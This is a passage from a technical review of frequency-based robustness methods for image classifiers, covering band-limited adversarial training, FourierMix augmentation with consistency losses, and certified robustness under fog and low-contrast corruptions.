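The waves helped less on CIFAR-10-C when training already included strong visual transformations. With PRIME, one such set, they raised accuracy only from 89.8% to 90.6%. The benefit shrank less on ImageNet-C. The waves alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 7 points (39.2% to 46.2%), and adding them to PRIME raised it by nearly 5 (49.2% to 53.9%).

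Vaish and colleagues' ImageNet heat maps show the largest improvements at middle and high frequencies. This may be because they draw the waves' frequencies uniformly up to the image size, which means few of the waves are as smooth as fog. Their main results average over all the corruptions, so the effect on fog and low contrast is unclear.

### Adversarial training in one band

Maiya and colleagues trained networks on band-limited attacks instead of random waves. They restricted the inner maximization of adversarial training to perturbations in one range of frequencies. They did this for four bands, and then for each of the 64 cosine frequencies of an 8 × 8 block. They attacked each of the 64 resulting networks at every frequency in turn.

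On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, networks resisted attacks at the frequencies they had trained on, including low ones. Low-frequency robustness therefore doesn't seem inherently out of reach for small perturbations, which helps answer a question Sharma and colleagues had left open. Their 2017 defences may have failed because of what they were trained on.

Training on middle or high frequencies also protected against a fairly broad range of other frequencies, more than training on low frequencies did. Some of this transfer may come from leakage, because Maiya and colleagues used ℓ∞ attacks, whose sign step moves some energy out of the chosen band. Training at one frequency therefore also included perturbations at others.

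Maiya and colleagues present their low-frequency result as a contradiction of Yin and colleagues, but the two experiments agree where they overlap. The network trained on fog noise became more robust to low-frequency waves but did worse in fog, which Maiya and colleagues did not test. Their perturbations change each pixel value by at most 8/255 and barely change the picture's contrast, while the harshest fog in the benchmark keeps only about 40% of the contrast. A network can therefore learn to withstand these perturbations without learning anything useful about fog.

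Maiya and colleagues also varied the balance between low and high frequencies in the training attack. If g_low and g_high are the parts of the loss gradient in the lower and upper halves of the spectrum, each attack step is

δ = λ · α · sign(g_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(g_high)

where α is the step size and λ is the weight on low frequencies. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, a larger λ gave higher robust accuracy under attack but lower clean accuracy. The gain had a limit: robust accuracy on ImageNet dropped steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10 it rose at first and then also fell steeply.

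Both drops probably occur because the training neglects frequencies that an attacker can still use. Maiya and colleagues attribute the ImageNet drop to the lower part of the upper half-spectrum, and the CIFAR-10 drop to high frequencies more generally. They conclude that a network needs adversarial training only at the frequencies that matter most. That requires knowing those frequencies in advance for each dataset, and the steep drops suggest that training on the wrong ones leaves the network vulnerable.

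### Changing the network as well as the training

Another approach builds a preference for certain frequencies into an adversarially trained network. Its developers have mainly measured accuracy under attack, so its effect on accuracy in fog is largely unknown.

The module of Bu and colleagues splits the network's internal features x into a low-frequency part x̂ and the remainder, then recombines them:

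output = α·x̂ + (1 − α)·(x − x̂), with α between 0.5 and 1

At α = 0.5 the output is x/2, which leaves the balance of frequencies unchanged, and at α = 1 only the low frequencies remain. The network learns α for each channel. In a large Wide ResNet, the learned values averaged 0.69 in the first stage and 0.77 in the third, so the third stage gave high frequencies about 30% of the weight of low ones.

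Bu and colleagues combined the module with AWP, a form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.9% to 55.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 85.2%. With ordinary adversarial training on the same architecture, the gain was only 0.4 points.

The module seems to strengthen networks mostly where they are already strong. In a test with random noise, it improved robustness to high-frequency noise more than adversarial training did. The natural network, the adversarially trained one and the one with the module were about equally robust to very low-frequency noise.

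AutoAttack is a reasonable test here because the module's filters are linear and don't hide the gradient. But Bu and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for the module. A natural choice would be one that searches only the low frequencies the module favours.

Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, add a pooling layer near the end of a Wide ResNet. The layer applies the Haar wavelet transform, which replaces each 2 × 2 block of features with one average and three differences (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). It then averages the four results. They intend this to shift high-frequency content towards low frequencies without discarding it.

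The formula does something simpler. For a block with values p, q in the top row and r, t in the bottom row, the four Haar coefficients are

(p + q + r + t)/2, (p − q + r − t)/2, (p + q − r − t)/2 and (p − q − r + t)/2

Their sum is 2p, so their average is p/2. The layer therefore keeps one value from each block, halves it and drops the other three. This is plain subsampling, which doesn't filter out high frequencies. A different sign convention only changes which value the layer keeps.

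The measured gains are accordingly small. Adding the layer to the Wide ResNet raised accuracy by 0.08 points under PGD and 0.28 points under another strong attack, but adding it to an ordinary ResNet lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.76 points. On CIFAR-10, the full method scored 51.8% under a targeted version of PGD from AutoAttack, compared with 51.6% for the strongest comparable baseline. Yan and colleagues also show a heat map with lower error at both ends of the spectrum, but the difference under attack is so small that it is hard to attribute to the wavelets.

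One test, which they describe as adaptive, uses BPDA, an attack that substitutes a smooth approximation for any step in a defence that blocks the gradient. The pooling layer is linear and doesn't block the gradient, so BPDA has no special advantage against it. The attack also looks weak. Ordinary PGD cut accuracy to 55% at the limit used in training, but BPDA left 47% accuracy at five times that limit (0.155 per pixel value).

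### Separate experts for different attacks

If training a network to resist disturbances at one frequency weakens its protection at another, the network could use different parts for different disturbances. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) applies this idea to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, which mostly add fine detail, and to colour attacks, which shift the colours of the whole image and so are mostly low-frequency.

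They give a geometric argument for why a single network struggles with both. To tell two classes apart, the loss must change by at least some amount C along a direction u that distinguishes them. The shortest gradient that achieves this has length C/‖u‖. If the network must also ignore colour changes, its gradient has to be perpendicular to every colour direction. In the ℓ2 case the shortest possible gradient then has length

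C / (‖u‖ · sin θ)

where θ is the angle between u and the space of colour changes. At θ = 30° the gradient doubles in length, and so does the damage from a very small ℓ2 attack. The argument shows that a conflict exists whenever the class difference partly involves colour, but the size of the conflict depends on θ, which Xie and colleagues don't measure.

Their defence, TaFD, first groups the training attacks into six clusters by how the energy of the attacked images divides among frequencies and between brightness and colour. A small classifier learns to recognise the cluster from the image. At several points in the main network, a learned mask selects frequencies of the internal features and sends them to one of six separate sets of convolution weights, called "experts".

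The accuracies below are percentages for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. ACE is one of five colour attacks. Mean-AT averages the training loss over all the attacks, and RAMP balances several norms.

| Training method | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5 | 36.7 | 2.9 | 13.3 |
| Mean-AT | 7.3 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| TaFD, one path for all images | 10.0 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 26.0 |
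| TaFD, experts without frequency masks | 15.1 | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.4 |
| TaFD | 13.6 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

TaFD has the highest average accuracy, but its ℓ∞ accuracy is only about half of RAMP's. An attacker who can choose among the seven attacks would leave TaFD with at most 13.6% accuracy, which is still better than Mean-AT's 7.3% or RAMP's 1.8% (under another colour attack).

The separate experts seem to contribute more than the frequency processing. Without them, the frequency-based network barely outperforms Mean-AT, while experts without frequency masks beat Mean-AT by nearly 4 points. Adding the masks gains another 2.5 points, more than half of which comes from better results against the ℓ2 attack rather than the colour attacks.

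Some baseline results are also odd. RAMP's ℓ∞ accuracy is 3.3% on CIFAR-10 but 25.5% on CIFAR-100, which is harder, so TaFD's lead over its competitors may partly reflect poor tuning of the baselines. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same architecture, TaFD ranked third with an average of 12.2%, behind MNG at 14.1% and Mean-AT at 13.5%.

Xie and colleagues used an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the whole system and tries to fool both the main network and the small classifier that acts as its router. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the router's accuracy dropped almost to zero, yet the main network was no less accurate than under the ordinary attack. They suggest that changing a perturbation to mislead the router makes it less effective, and that the attacker's two goals compete. The second reason makes the test less demanding than it sounds. A more direct attack would pick one expert, search for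 an image that this expert misclassifies, and require only that the router send the image there.

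## Does FourierMix close the gap for certified classifiers?

FourierMix does not close the gap, at least on the standard corruption benchmarks. Sun and colleagues designed it to alter training images across all spatial frequencies. With its consistency loss, it gives smoothed classifiers larger certified radii on high-, mid- and low-frequency corruptions. But the high-frequency radii grow about as much as the low-frequency ones on CIFAR-10 and more on ImageNet, so the gap between them stays about the same or widens. The ratio between them improves a little, and the gap in certified accuracy narrows a little.

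### How FourierMix alters a picture

FourierMix borrows its overall structure, a mixture of several random chains, from AugMix. Each FourierMix chain has four steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the image x and multiply each amplitude by its own random factor between 1 − s_A and 1 + s_A.
2. Shift each phase by a random angle, drawn from a Gaussian distribution cut off at −s_P and s_P.
3. Invert the transform to get a picture x_F.
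4. Blend x_F with a randomly rotated, sheared or shifted copy of the original, T(x), which is an affine transformation.

The method then averages the chains with random weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and blends the average with the original:

x_aug = m·x + (1 − m) · Σ wᵢ · ( tᵢ·x_Fᵢ + (1 − tᵢ)·Tᵢ(x) )

The blending weights m and tᵢ are also random, between 0 and 1.

The limits s_A and s_P have five severity levels. On CIFAR-10, s_A runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and s_P from 15° to 45°. On ImageNet, s_P runs from 45° to 135°, because larger images stay recognisable under bigger phase shifts. The Gaussian has a standard deviation of 5 radians, far wider than the cut-offs, so on CIFAR-10 the phase shifts are practically uniform between them.

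### Why proportional changes cover the spectrum

FourierMix changes each grating in proportion to its existing strength, whereas pixel noise adds the same power to all of them. The amplitude and phase of a grating together form one complex number, and a chain multiplies that number by a·e^(iθ), where a is the random factor and θ the random angle. Treating the angle as uniform, the expected energy of the change, as a share of the grating's original energy, is

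E |a·e^(iθ) − 1|² = 2 + s_A²/3 − 2·sin(s_P)/s_P

This formula does not include frequency, so the share is the same for coarse and fine gratings. On CIFAR-10, it is about 4% at the mildest severity and 32% at the harshest. By the earlier estimate for a typical CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has about 2% of the image's power at one cycle and five times the image's power at sixteen cycles.

FourierMix covers frequencies evenly only relative to the photograph's spectrum. In absolute terms, its changes have the same spectrum as the photograph, so most of their energy is at low frequencies, where Gaussian augmentation leaves a network untrained.

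The same arithmetic shows that FourierMix keeps nearly all of a picture's coarse contrast, a limitation that Sun and colleagues don't discuss. The part of the altered picture that still lines up with the original has an average strength of sin(s_P)/s_P, which on CIFAR-10 is never below 0.90, and the random factors strengthen a grating as often as they weaken it. Fog and low contrast, however, weaken all of a picture's gratings together. If this fading causes much of the loss in certified radius, as the measurements on individual corruptions suggested, FourierMix trains the network on the wrong kind of low-frequency change.

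### A consistency loss with two levels

A certified radius grows as the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image agree more, and a consistency loss trains the classifier for that agreement directly. Sun and colleagues' version, hierarchical consistency regularisation (HCR), penalises disagreement both among predictions on noisy copies and among predictions on copies augmented with FourierMix.

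For each training image x₀, FourierMix makes two altered versions, x₁ and x₂. Each of the three pictures then gets two draws of Gaussian noise, δ₁ and δ₂, which gives six inputs. Let F be the network's predicted probabilities, F̄ⱼ their average over the two noisy copies of picture j, and F̄ the average over all six. The loss measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p·log(p/q), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The lower level compares the noisy copies of one picture:

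L_G(j) = ½ · Σᵢ KL( F(xⱼ + δᵢ) ‖ F̄ⱼ )

The upper level compares the three pictures and adds the lower level:

L_HCR = ⅓ · Σⱼ [ λ·KL( F̄ⱼ ‖ F̄ ) + η·L_G(j) ]

Training minimises this plus the ordinary classification loss on the two noisy copies of x₀. As written, the formula applies no labels to the altered pictures, so they affect training only by pushing the network to treat them like the original.

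The weights are large, with λ = 40 and η = 10 on CIFAR-10, λ = 20 and η = 10 on CIFAR-100, and λ = η = 5 on ImageNet. Suppose a two-class network assigns the correct class a probability of 90% on one noisy copy and 50% on the other. The classification loss averages 0.40, while L_G is 0.10, or 1.0 after multiplying by η = 10. The network is then penalized more for the disagreement between copies than for its uncertainty about the correct class. However, the consistency loss doesn't use the label, so the network can also reduce it by making the same wrong prediction on both copies.

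### Results on CIFAR-10-C

Sun and colleagues used the same network designs and noise levels as for their baseline measurements. The table gives the average certified radius (ACR) for each group, the high–low gap, and the low-frequency ACR divided by the high-frequency ACR.

| Training | Clean | All 15 | High | Mid | Low | Gap | Low ÷ high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.134 | 0.69 |
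| Gaussian + consistency | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 | 0.174 | 0.67 |
| AugMix | 0.452 | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.383 | 0.324 | 0.125 | 0.72 |
| AugMix + HCR | 0.520 | 0.437 | 0.497 | 0.444 | 0.369 | 0.128 | 0.74 |
| FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.326 | 0.127 | 0.72 |
| FourierMix + HCR | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.74 |

"Gaussian + consistency", a method Jeong and Shin introduced in 2020, penalises differences between a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an otherwise unaltered image. It uses no frequency-based augmentation, yet it raises the mean ACR by 0.076, which is 78% of the full method's gain of 0.097. FourierMix without a consistency loss raises the mean by only 0.025, about the same as AugMix.

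On top of consistency training, FourierMix does help where it is supposed to. Going from "Gaussian + consistency" to "FourierMix + HCR" adds 0.038 to the low-frequency ACR, 0.022 to the mid-frequency one and only 0.001 to the high-frequency one. The gap shrinks from 0.174 to 0.137, which is roughly where it was before anyone added a consistency loss. (The 0.003 between 0.134 and 0.137 is too small to mean anything with 500 test images per corruption and severity.)

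The comparison with AugMix is less favourable to the idea of spectral coverage. When both use HCR, FourierMix gains 0.024 over AugMix on high-frequency corruptions, 0.029 on mid-frequency ones and 0.015 on low-frequency ones. A method that works by filling in missing low frequencies should gain most on low-frequency corruptions. Sun and colleagues also don't report a version with only the affine transformations, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the Fourier operations. Rotations, shears and shifts helped more on corrupted images than added waves did in the earlier experiments with ordinary classifiers.

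The ACR improves under fog and low contrast, but these remain the worst of the 15 corruptions. In fog, it rises from 0.187 with Gaussian augmentation (41% of that classifier's clean ACR) to 0.235 with consistency (44%) and 0.275 with FourierMix and HCR (51%). At low contrast, the corresponding ACRs are 0.137 (30%), 0.185 (35%) and 0.220 (41%). SmoothAdv and MACER gained less as a share of clean ACR, keeping 43% in fog and 34% at low contrast.

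AutoAugment did very well in fog for ordinary classifiers, but it helped certified classifiers little. It raised the fog ACR only to 0.201 and the contrast ACR to 0.158, and it lowered the clean ACR to 0.411. Sun and colleagues think it overfits to CIFAR-10-C, because its operations overlap with that benchmark's corruptions and it did worse than plain Gaussian augmentation (0.304 against 0.314) on a second benchmark, CIFAR-10-C̄. The second benchmark has ten corruptions, mostly at low and middle frequencies, chosen to look unlike the original 15. On it, consistency alone raised the mean ACR to 0.393 and FourierMix with HCR raised it to 0.419, so consistency again accounts for about three quarters of the gain.

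On CIFAR-100-C, the gap widens from 0.077 with Gaussian augmentation to 0.113 with consistency and 0.108 with FourierMix combined with HCR. The low-to-high ratios are 0.63, 0.60 and 0.65, respectively.

### A second measurement of the consistency loss

The case for FourierMix depends partly on the claim that consistency training by itself favours high frequencies. Jeong and colleagues independently certified classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, and their results, averaged within the three frequency groups, do not match this claim. Like consistency training, their own confidence-based training method, CAT-RS, uses no frequency-based augmentation.

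| Training | High ACR | Low ACR | Gap | Low ÷ high | High accuracy (%) | Low accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.406 | 0.273 | 0.133 | 0.67 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| Gaussian + consistency | 0.500 | 0.366 | 0.135 | 0.73 | 69.6 | 58.4 |
| CAT-RS | 0.538 | 0.393 | 0.145 | 0.73 | 76.3 | 61.0 |

Here the consistency loss leaves the gap unchanged and brings the ratio to 0.73, close to the 0.74 that Sun and colleagues got from FourierMix with HCR. The consistency loss raises the low-frequency ACR by 0.093 and CAT-RS raises it by 0.120, both more than the 0.083 that their full method adds to their own baseline.

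The two studies used different trained networks and samples, so each set of figures can be compared only with its own baseline. The widening that FourierMix appears to reverse may be specific to one network or choice of settings. It is hard to be confident that spectral coverage contributes much on CIFAR-10 without several training runs of each method.

### Do more foggy pictures get the right label?

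The accuracy columns in that table suggest a problem with any ACR gain from the consistency loss. The loss raised low-frequency ACR by a third because the network certified larger radii around images it could already recognise. Accuracy across the low-frequency images fell by 0.7 points. In fog it fell from 52.4% to 49.2%, and at low contrast from 39.4% to 35.6%.

*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports the same pattern for a vision transformer pretrained on images and text. At σ = 0.25, adding the consistency loss to Gaussian augmentation raised the clean ACR from 0.479 to 0.517 but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 88.3% to 84.7%. At σ = 1, CIFAR-10-C accuracy fell from 72.4% to 61.3%.

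Sun, Mao and colleagues showed that a method can raise the ACR by neglecting hard images. They discarded hard images during training, gave easy ones more weight and searched for difficult noise, and achieved the highest ACR then reported on CIFAR-10. In their measurements, consistency training also shifted influence from hard images towards easy ones, though less than SmoothAdv did.

For FourierMix itself there is better news. Sun and colleagues report the share of CIFAR-10-C images with a correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.25, a measure that can't rise just because easy images get larger radii. In per cent:

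| Network and training | Clean | High | Mid | Low | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, Gaussian | 65.4 | 61.9 | 53.7 | 44.6 | 17.3 |
| ResNet-110, FourierMix | 69.2 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 52.2 | 14.6 |
| ResNet-18, Gaussian | 65.0 | 61.6 | 52.9 | 42.8 | 18.8 |
| ResNet-18, FourierMix | 67.8 | 62.5 | 58.5 | 46.2 | 16.3 |

With both networks, the low-frequency corruptions gain more than the high-frequency ones, and the gap narrows by about 2.5 points. This is the best evidence that the method reduces the imbalance on CIFAR-10. The result probably differs from the ACR result because many images in the high-frequency group already had radii above 0.25, and enlarging those radii raises the ACR but not the number of images above that threshold. The comparison has no row for consistency training alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement is due to FourierMix.

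### ImageNet: better under brown noise, still lost in fog

In the ImageNet results, "simple consistency" means the penalty from the original AugMix, which compares altered versions of an image in one step. The last two columns come from ImageNet-C̄, the ImageNet counterpart of the second benchmark. Brown noise is noise concentrated at low frequencies, and plasma noise is a cloud-like random pattern.

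| Training | All 15 | High | Low | Gap | Low ÷ high | Fog | Contrast | Brown noise | Plasma noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.155 | 0.230 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.284 | 0.065 |
| Gaussian + consistency | 0.395 | 0.581 | 0.220 | 0.361 | 0.38 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.395 | 0.113 |
| AugMix + simple consistency | 0.391 | 0.550 | 0.238 | 0.312 | 0.43 | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.381 | 0.121 |
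| FourierMix + simple consistency | 0.399 | 0.564 | 0.242 | 0.322 | 0.43 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.544 | 0.227 |
| FourierMix + HCR | 0.397 | 0.567 | 0.239 | 0.328 | 0.42 | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.535 | 0.215 |

The consistency loss accounts for 0.139 of the 0.141 gain in the mean. The full method widens the gap by more than 40%, while the ratio barely changes. The second level of the consistency loss adds nothing here. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a strict penalty increases the radii but lowers accuracy on a hard dataset, leaving the average about the same.

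On foggy images, FourierMix with HCR triples the ACR, but only to 0.039, which is 5% of the same network's ACR on clean images. AugMix does equally well.

By contrast, FourierMix has a far higher ACR than every alternative under brown noise, and it doubles the ACR under plasma noise. These two corruptions account for its entire lead over consistency training on ImageNet-C̄. Over the other eight, the mean ACR is 0.421 for FourierMix with simple consistency and 0.430 for Gaussian augmentation with consistency.

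This split is expected from how FourierMix works. Randomly shifting phases and rescaling amplitudes amounts to adding noise with the photograph's own spectrum, which is much like that of brown noise. By the formula given earlier, the change has up to 1.5 times the energy of the original on ImageNet, where the phase shifts reach 135°, but only up to 0.32 times on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 under brown noise, FourierMix with HCR reaches 0.317, only slightly above the 0.303 of consistency training. Fog also fades the picture, which FourierMix does not prepare a network for. Still, FourierMix does not make results in fog worse, unlike the earlier training on noise with the spectrum of fog.

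### Part of the gap is out of reach

If the earlier fading formula is right, no change to the training data could close the gap at a fixed σ. How much of the gap might better training still remove?

Jeong and colleagues measured clean ACRs of 0.552, 0.720 and 0.756 for consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The harshest contrast loss requires a noise level above σ = 1, where we assume an ACR of about 0.7. Interpolating between the measured values then gives a rough ACR limit of 0.29 for the contrast corruption on CIFAR-10-C. For fog, the fading alone limits ACR to about 0.39. FourierMix with HCR reaches 0.220 on contrast and 0.275 on fog.

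If both corruptions reached their limits and nothing else changed, the low-frequency ACR would be about 0.42 and the gap would be about 0.10, compared with the 0.137 that Sun and colleagues measured. Better handling of faded images could therefore close perhaps a quarter of the remaining gap. The limits depend on how well networks perform under heavy noise, so a better base classifier would raise them.

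Equal radii may therefore be the wrong target for these two corruptions. A more useful target would be the radius that the remaining contrast allows.

### The CIFAR-F test sets

Sun and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks cover the spectrum unevenly, so a method can look good on one and poor on another. They therefore introduce two benchmarks, CIFAR-10-F and CIFAR-100-F, in which each test set adds noise centred on one frequency. The code repository *FourierMix* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2022) offers both for download.

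The amplitude of the noise at frequency f is

P(f) / (|f − f_c| + 1)^α · U(0.8, 1.2)

Here f_c is the centre frequency, α sets how tightly the noise clusters around it, and U is a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. P(f) is the average amplitude of clean images at frequency f, clipped at both ends so the noise doesn't destroy the image content. The phases are completely random. After inverting the transform, the researchers rescale the noise to a norm of 8, 10 or 12 and add it to the image. With 16 centre frequencies, four values of α (0.5, 1, 2 and 3) and three norms, each benchmark has 192 test sets.

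Only the sets with large α isolate one part of the spectrum, which matters for interpreting the results. If we ignore clipping and assume that clean amplitudes fall as 1/f, noise with f_c = 16 and α = 3 has about 98% of its energy at sixteen cycles. With α = 0.5, about a third of the energy is at four cycles or below, because the factor P(f) gives much more weight to low frequencies.

FourierMix with HCR outperformed the other methods across the spectrum. Averaged over all the test sets, its ACR was 11.8% higher than AugMix with HCR on CIFAR-10-F and 16.0% higher on CIFAR-100-F. Sun and colleagues describe classifiers trained with AugMix or AutoAugment as relatively biased towards low-frequency corruptions. On CIFAR-10-F, the curves for AugMix and Gaussian augmentation, both with simple consistency, cross at middle frequencies. At α = 2 and 3, the ACRs dip in the middle of the range, which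 the researchers interpret as a weakness to low-to-mid frequencies.

This test may not be fully independent of FourierMix, the method it favours. Sun and colleagues say that FourierMix doesn't overfit to the test sets, since the formulas and even the visible patterns differ. They do differ, in that FourierMix rescales an image's own gratings, while the test adds a pattern unrelated to the image and concentrated around one frequency. But both use random phases, and both scale their changes to the amplitudes of natural images. FourierMix's lead over AugMix with HCR is also much larger here than elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 it is 5.3% on the original corruptions, 6.6% on the second benchmark and 11.8% on CIFAR-10-F. On CIFAR-100 the corresponding figures are 4.8%, 7.6% and 16.0%.

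This pattern does not prove that the test is biased, because a wider spread of frequencies could also produce it. A bigger drawback is that CIFAR-F leaves the photograph at full contrast, so a classifier could do well on all 192 test sets and still fail in fog, much as the ImageNet network improved under brown noise.

The paper is inconsistent about how well FourierMix works. Its abstract says it "helps eliminate the spectral bias of certifiably robust models", but its closing discussion calls the gap between high- and low-frequency guarantees an open problem. The benchmark results support the closing discussion.

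### Mixing spectra and adapting at test time

Sun and colleagues compared FourierMix with FACT, another augmentation that works on the Fourier transform. FACT mixes the amplitudes of two training images, so the change at each frequency depends on how much the two happen to differ there. With simple consistency in both cases, the ACRs on CIFAR-10-C were:

| Training | Clean | All 15 | High | Mid | Low |
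|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACT | 0.503 | 0.410 | 0.478 | 0.406 | 0.345 |
| FourierMix | 0.522 | 0.444 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.375 |

FACT has the same low-frequency ACR as Gaussian augmentation with consistency, and its other figures are lower. Its high–low gap (0.133) is slightly smaller than that of FourierMix with HCR (0.137), but a smaller gap is not an improvement if it comes from doing worse on high frequencies.

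Test-time adaptation by recalculating the normalisation statistics had failed in fog and at low contrast, and it didn't help with any other corruption either. It lowered the mean ACR from 0.363 to 0.356. A second method, TENT, also adjusts the scale and offset of each normalisation layer to make the network's predictions more confident. It didn't improve the results for any corruption either, and its mean ACR was 0.357. The smoothing theorem holds only if the base classifier stays fixed during voting, so the researchers could adapt the network only once for each corruption, before certifying it. The test is therefore weak evidence about adaptation in general, but it gives no reason to prefer adaptation to augmentation.

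### Work since 2022

FourierMix appears to have no published replication, and no later method appears to report certified radii separately for high- and low-frequency corruptions and show a smaller gap. Research on certified robustness under changed test images has mostly studied changes other than frequency, such as shifts between image domains. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that a network's learned tolerance of noise and geometric deformations carried over to images from domains absent from its training. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) presents a method intended to preserve certificates across domains by removing the network's reliance on features that only happen to accompany a class.

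The most promising successor for faded pictures may be *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, although the paper does not mention them. It combines smoothed classifiers with different noise levels in a cascade. The cascade starts with the largest noise level, σ, and accepts the answer if one class clearly has more than half of the votes. Otherwise it tries the next smaller σ, and it abstains if no level gives a clear answer. A sharp, bright picture can then get the large certified radius that heavy noise allows, while a faint one can be classified at a lower noise level where it is still recognisable.

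The certificate has to allow for the possibility that an attacker wakes up an earlier classifier. If the cascade stops at σ_k with a vote share p, the radius is the smaller of σ_k·Φ⁻¹(p) and the lowest value of

σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − p_j,c)

over every larger noise level σ_j and every class c other than the chosen one, where p_j,c is an upper bound on that class's share of the votes. A classifier that almost settled on a wrong answer at high noise therefore shrinks the radius, even if the final vote is unanimous.

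On CIFAR-10, a cascade of σ = 0.25 and 0.5 with a specially tuned denoiser had an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.680 on clean images and 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.646 and 84.9% for ordinary diffusion-denoised smoothing at σ = 0.5. Both accuracies are averages over all 15 corruptions and count an abstention as correct if the classifier gets the image right without smoothing. Abstentions are probably common in fog, so this rule could hide much of the accuracy loss on fog images.

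## Can a certificate be made to cover low-frequency changes?

A certificate can cover a large low-frequency change if someone specifies the kind of change in advance. Researchers have certified 87% of CIFAR-10 test images against any uniform shift in brightness of up to 0.4, whereas ordinary smoothing can't certify a shift of 0.1. The successful methods keep the smoothing theorem but change the noise, either by making it stronger in some directions or by randomising the brightness itself. Nobody seems to have produced a certificate like this for fog.

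### Noise with a different strength at each frequency

Standard smoothing adds equally strong noise at every frequency, so its certified ball gives every frequency the same allowance. Suppose instead that the noise has standard deviation σ(k) at frequency k, and let δ̂(k) be the coefficient of a change δ in an orthonormal transform, such as a suitably scaled cosine transform. Now divide every coefficient by σ(k). Statisticians call this whitening, because the noise then has standard deviation 1 in every direction. The base classifier can undo the division before it labels the picture, so its votes stay the same. In the whitened coordinates the standard theorem applies with σ = 1, and it certifies every change for which

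Σ |δ̂(k)|² / σ(k)² < R², with R = ½ · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

In the original coordinates, this set is an ellipsoid that extends σ(k)R along frequency k. If every σ(k) equals σ, it is the usual ball of radius σR.

In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), Hong, Kundu and colleagues prove a version of the certificate for noise multiplied by any invertible matrix, which includes scaling by frequency. They consider a full matrix impractical for large images because it would have about 23 billion entries for ImageNet. Frequency-shaped noise would avoid this problem because it needs only one number per frequency and a fast transform.

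### Certifying a brighter picture

A uniform brightening of a 32 × 32 colour image moves all 3,072 values together, along a single direction. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 along that direction shifts each value by only 2/√3072, or about 0.036. Brightening the picture by 0.1 has a norm of 5.54, so the certificate covers it if

5.54 / 2 = 2.77 < R

If pB is taken as 1 − pA, R equals Φ⁻¹(pA), and the base classifier must return the same label for at least 99.72% of noisy copies. Establishing this would take about 2,500 copies, all given the same label, instead of the 10¹⁰⁹ needed at σ = 0.25.

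The other directions can keep their standard deviation of 0.25, in which case the extra noise adds only 2% to the total noise energy. But the 99.72% vote has to hold under all of the noise together, which is hard to achieve. At σ = 0.25, such a vote corresponds to an ordinary radius of 0.69, and the network in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reached a radius of 0.5 on only 42% of images. Raising the standard deviation of the brightness noise to 8, which shifts each value by about 0.14, lowers the required vote to 76%. The network would have to learn to ignore such shifts, but this should be fairly easy.

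In the extreme case, the classifier subtracts each picture's mean brightness before labelling it. A uniform shift of any size then has no effect, unless it pushes pixels to black or white. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly removes many directions at once by projecting each image onto a low-dimensional subspace. It adds the noise there, so changes in the discarded directions can't affect the label. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house-number photographs), its certified regions were orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of earlier smoothing methods. But the directions a classifier can most easily do without are probably mostly fine detail, and smoothed classifiers are already robust to changes there.

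No published certificate appears to use noise shaped in the Fourier, cosine or wavelet domain. The nearest recent work may be *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which puts a low-pass cosine mask inside a certified network. The mask removes high frequencies because attackers are thought to hide perturbations there, but it lets low-frequency changes through at full strength.

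### Ellipsoids that follow pixels or data

Most published methods vary the noise from pixel to pixel. In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) choose a standard deviation for each pixel of each test image. They make the certified ellipsoid as large as possible while requiring it to contain the largest ball they could certify with the same noise level at every pixel.

Such an ellipsoid can allow more change in one corner of a picture than in another, but it allows little more change in smooth shading than in fine detail. A coarse grating and a fine one of equal strength both alter nearly every pixel, so they use up about the same share of the allowed change.

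Eiras and colleagues compare certified regions by volume. Their "proxy radius" is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid:

proxy radius = R · (σ₁ · σ₂ · … · σₙ)^(1/n)

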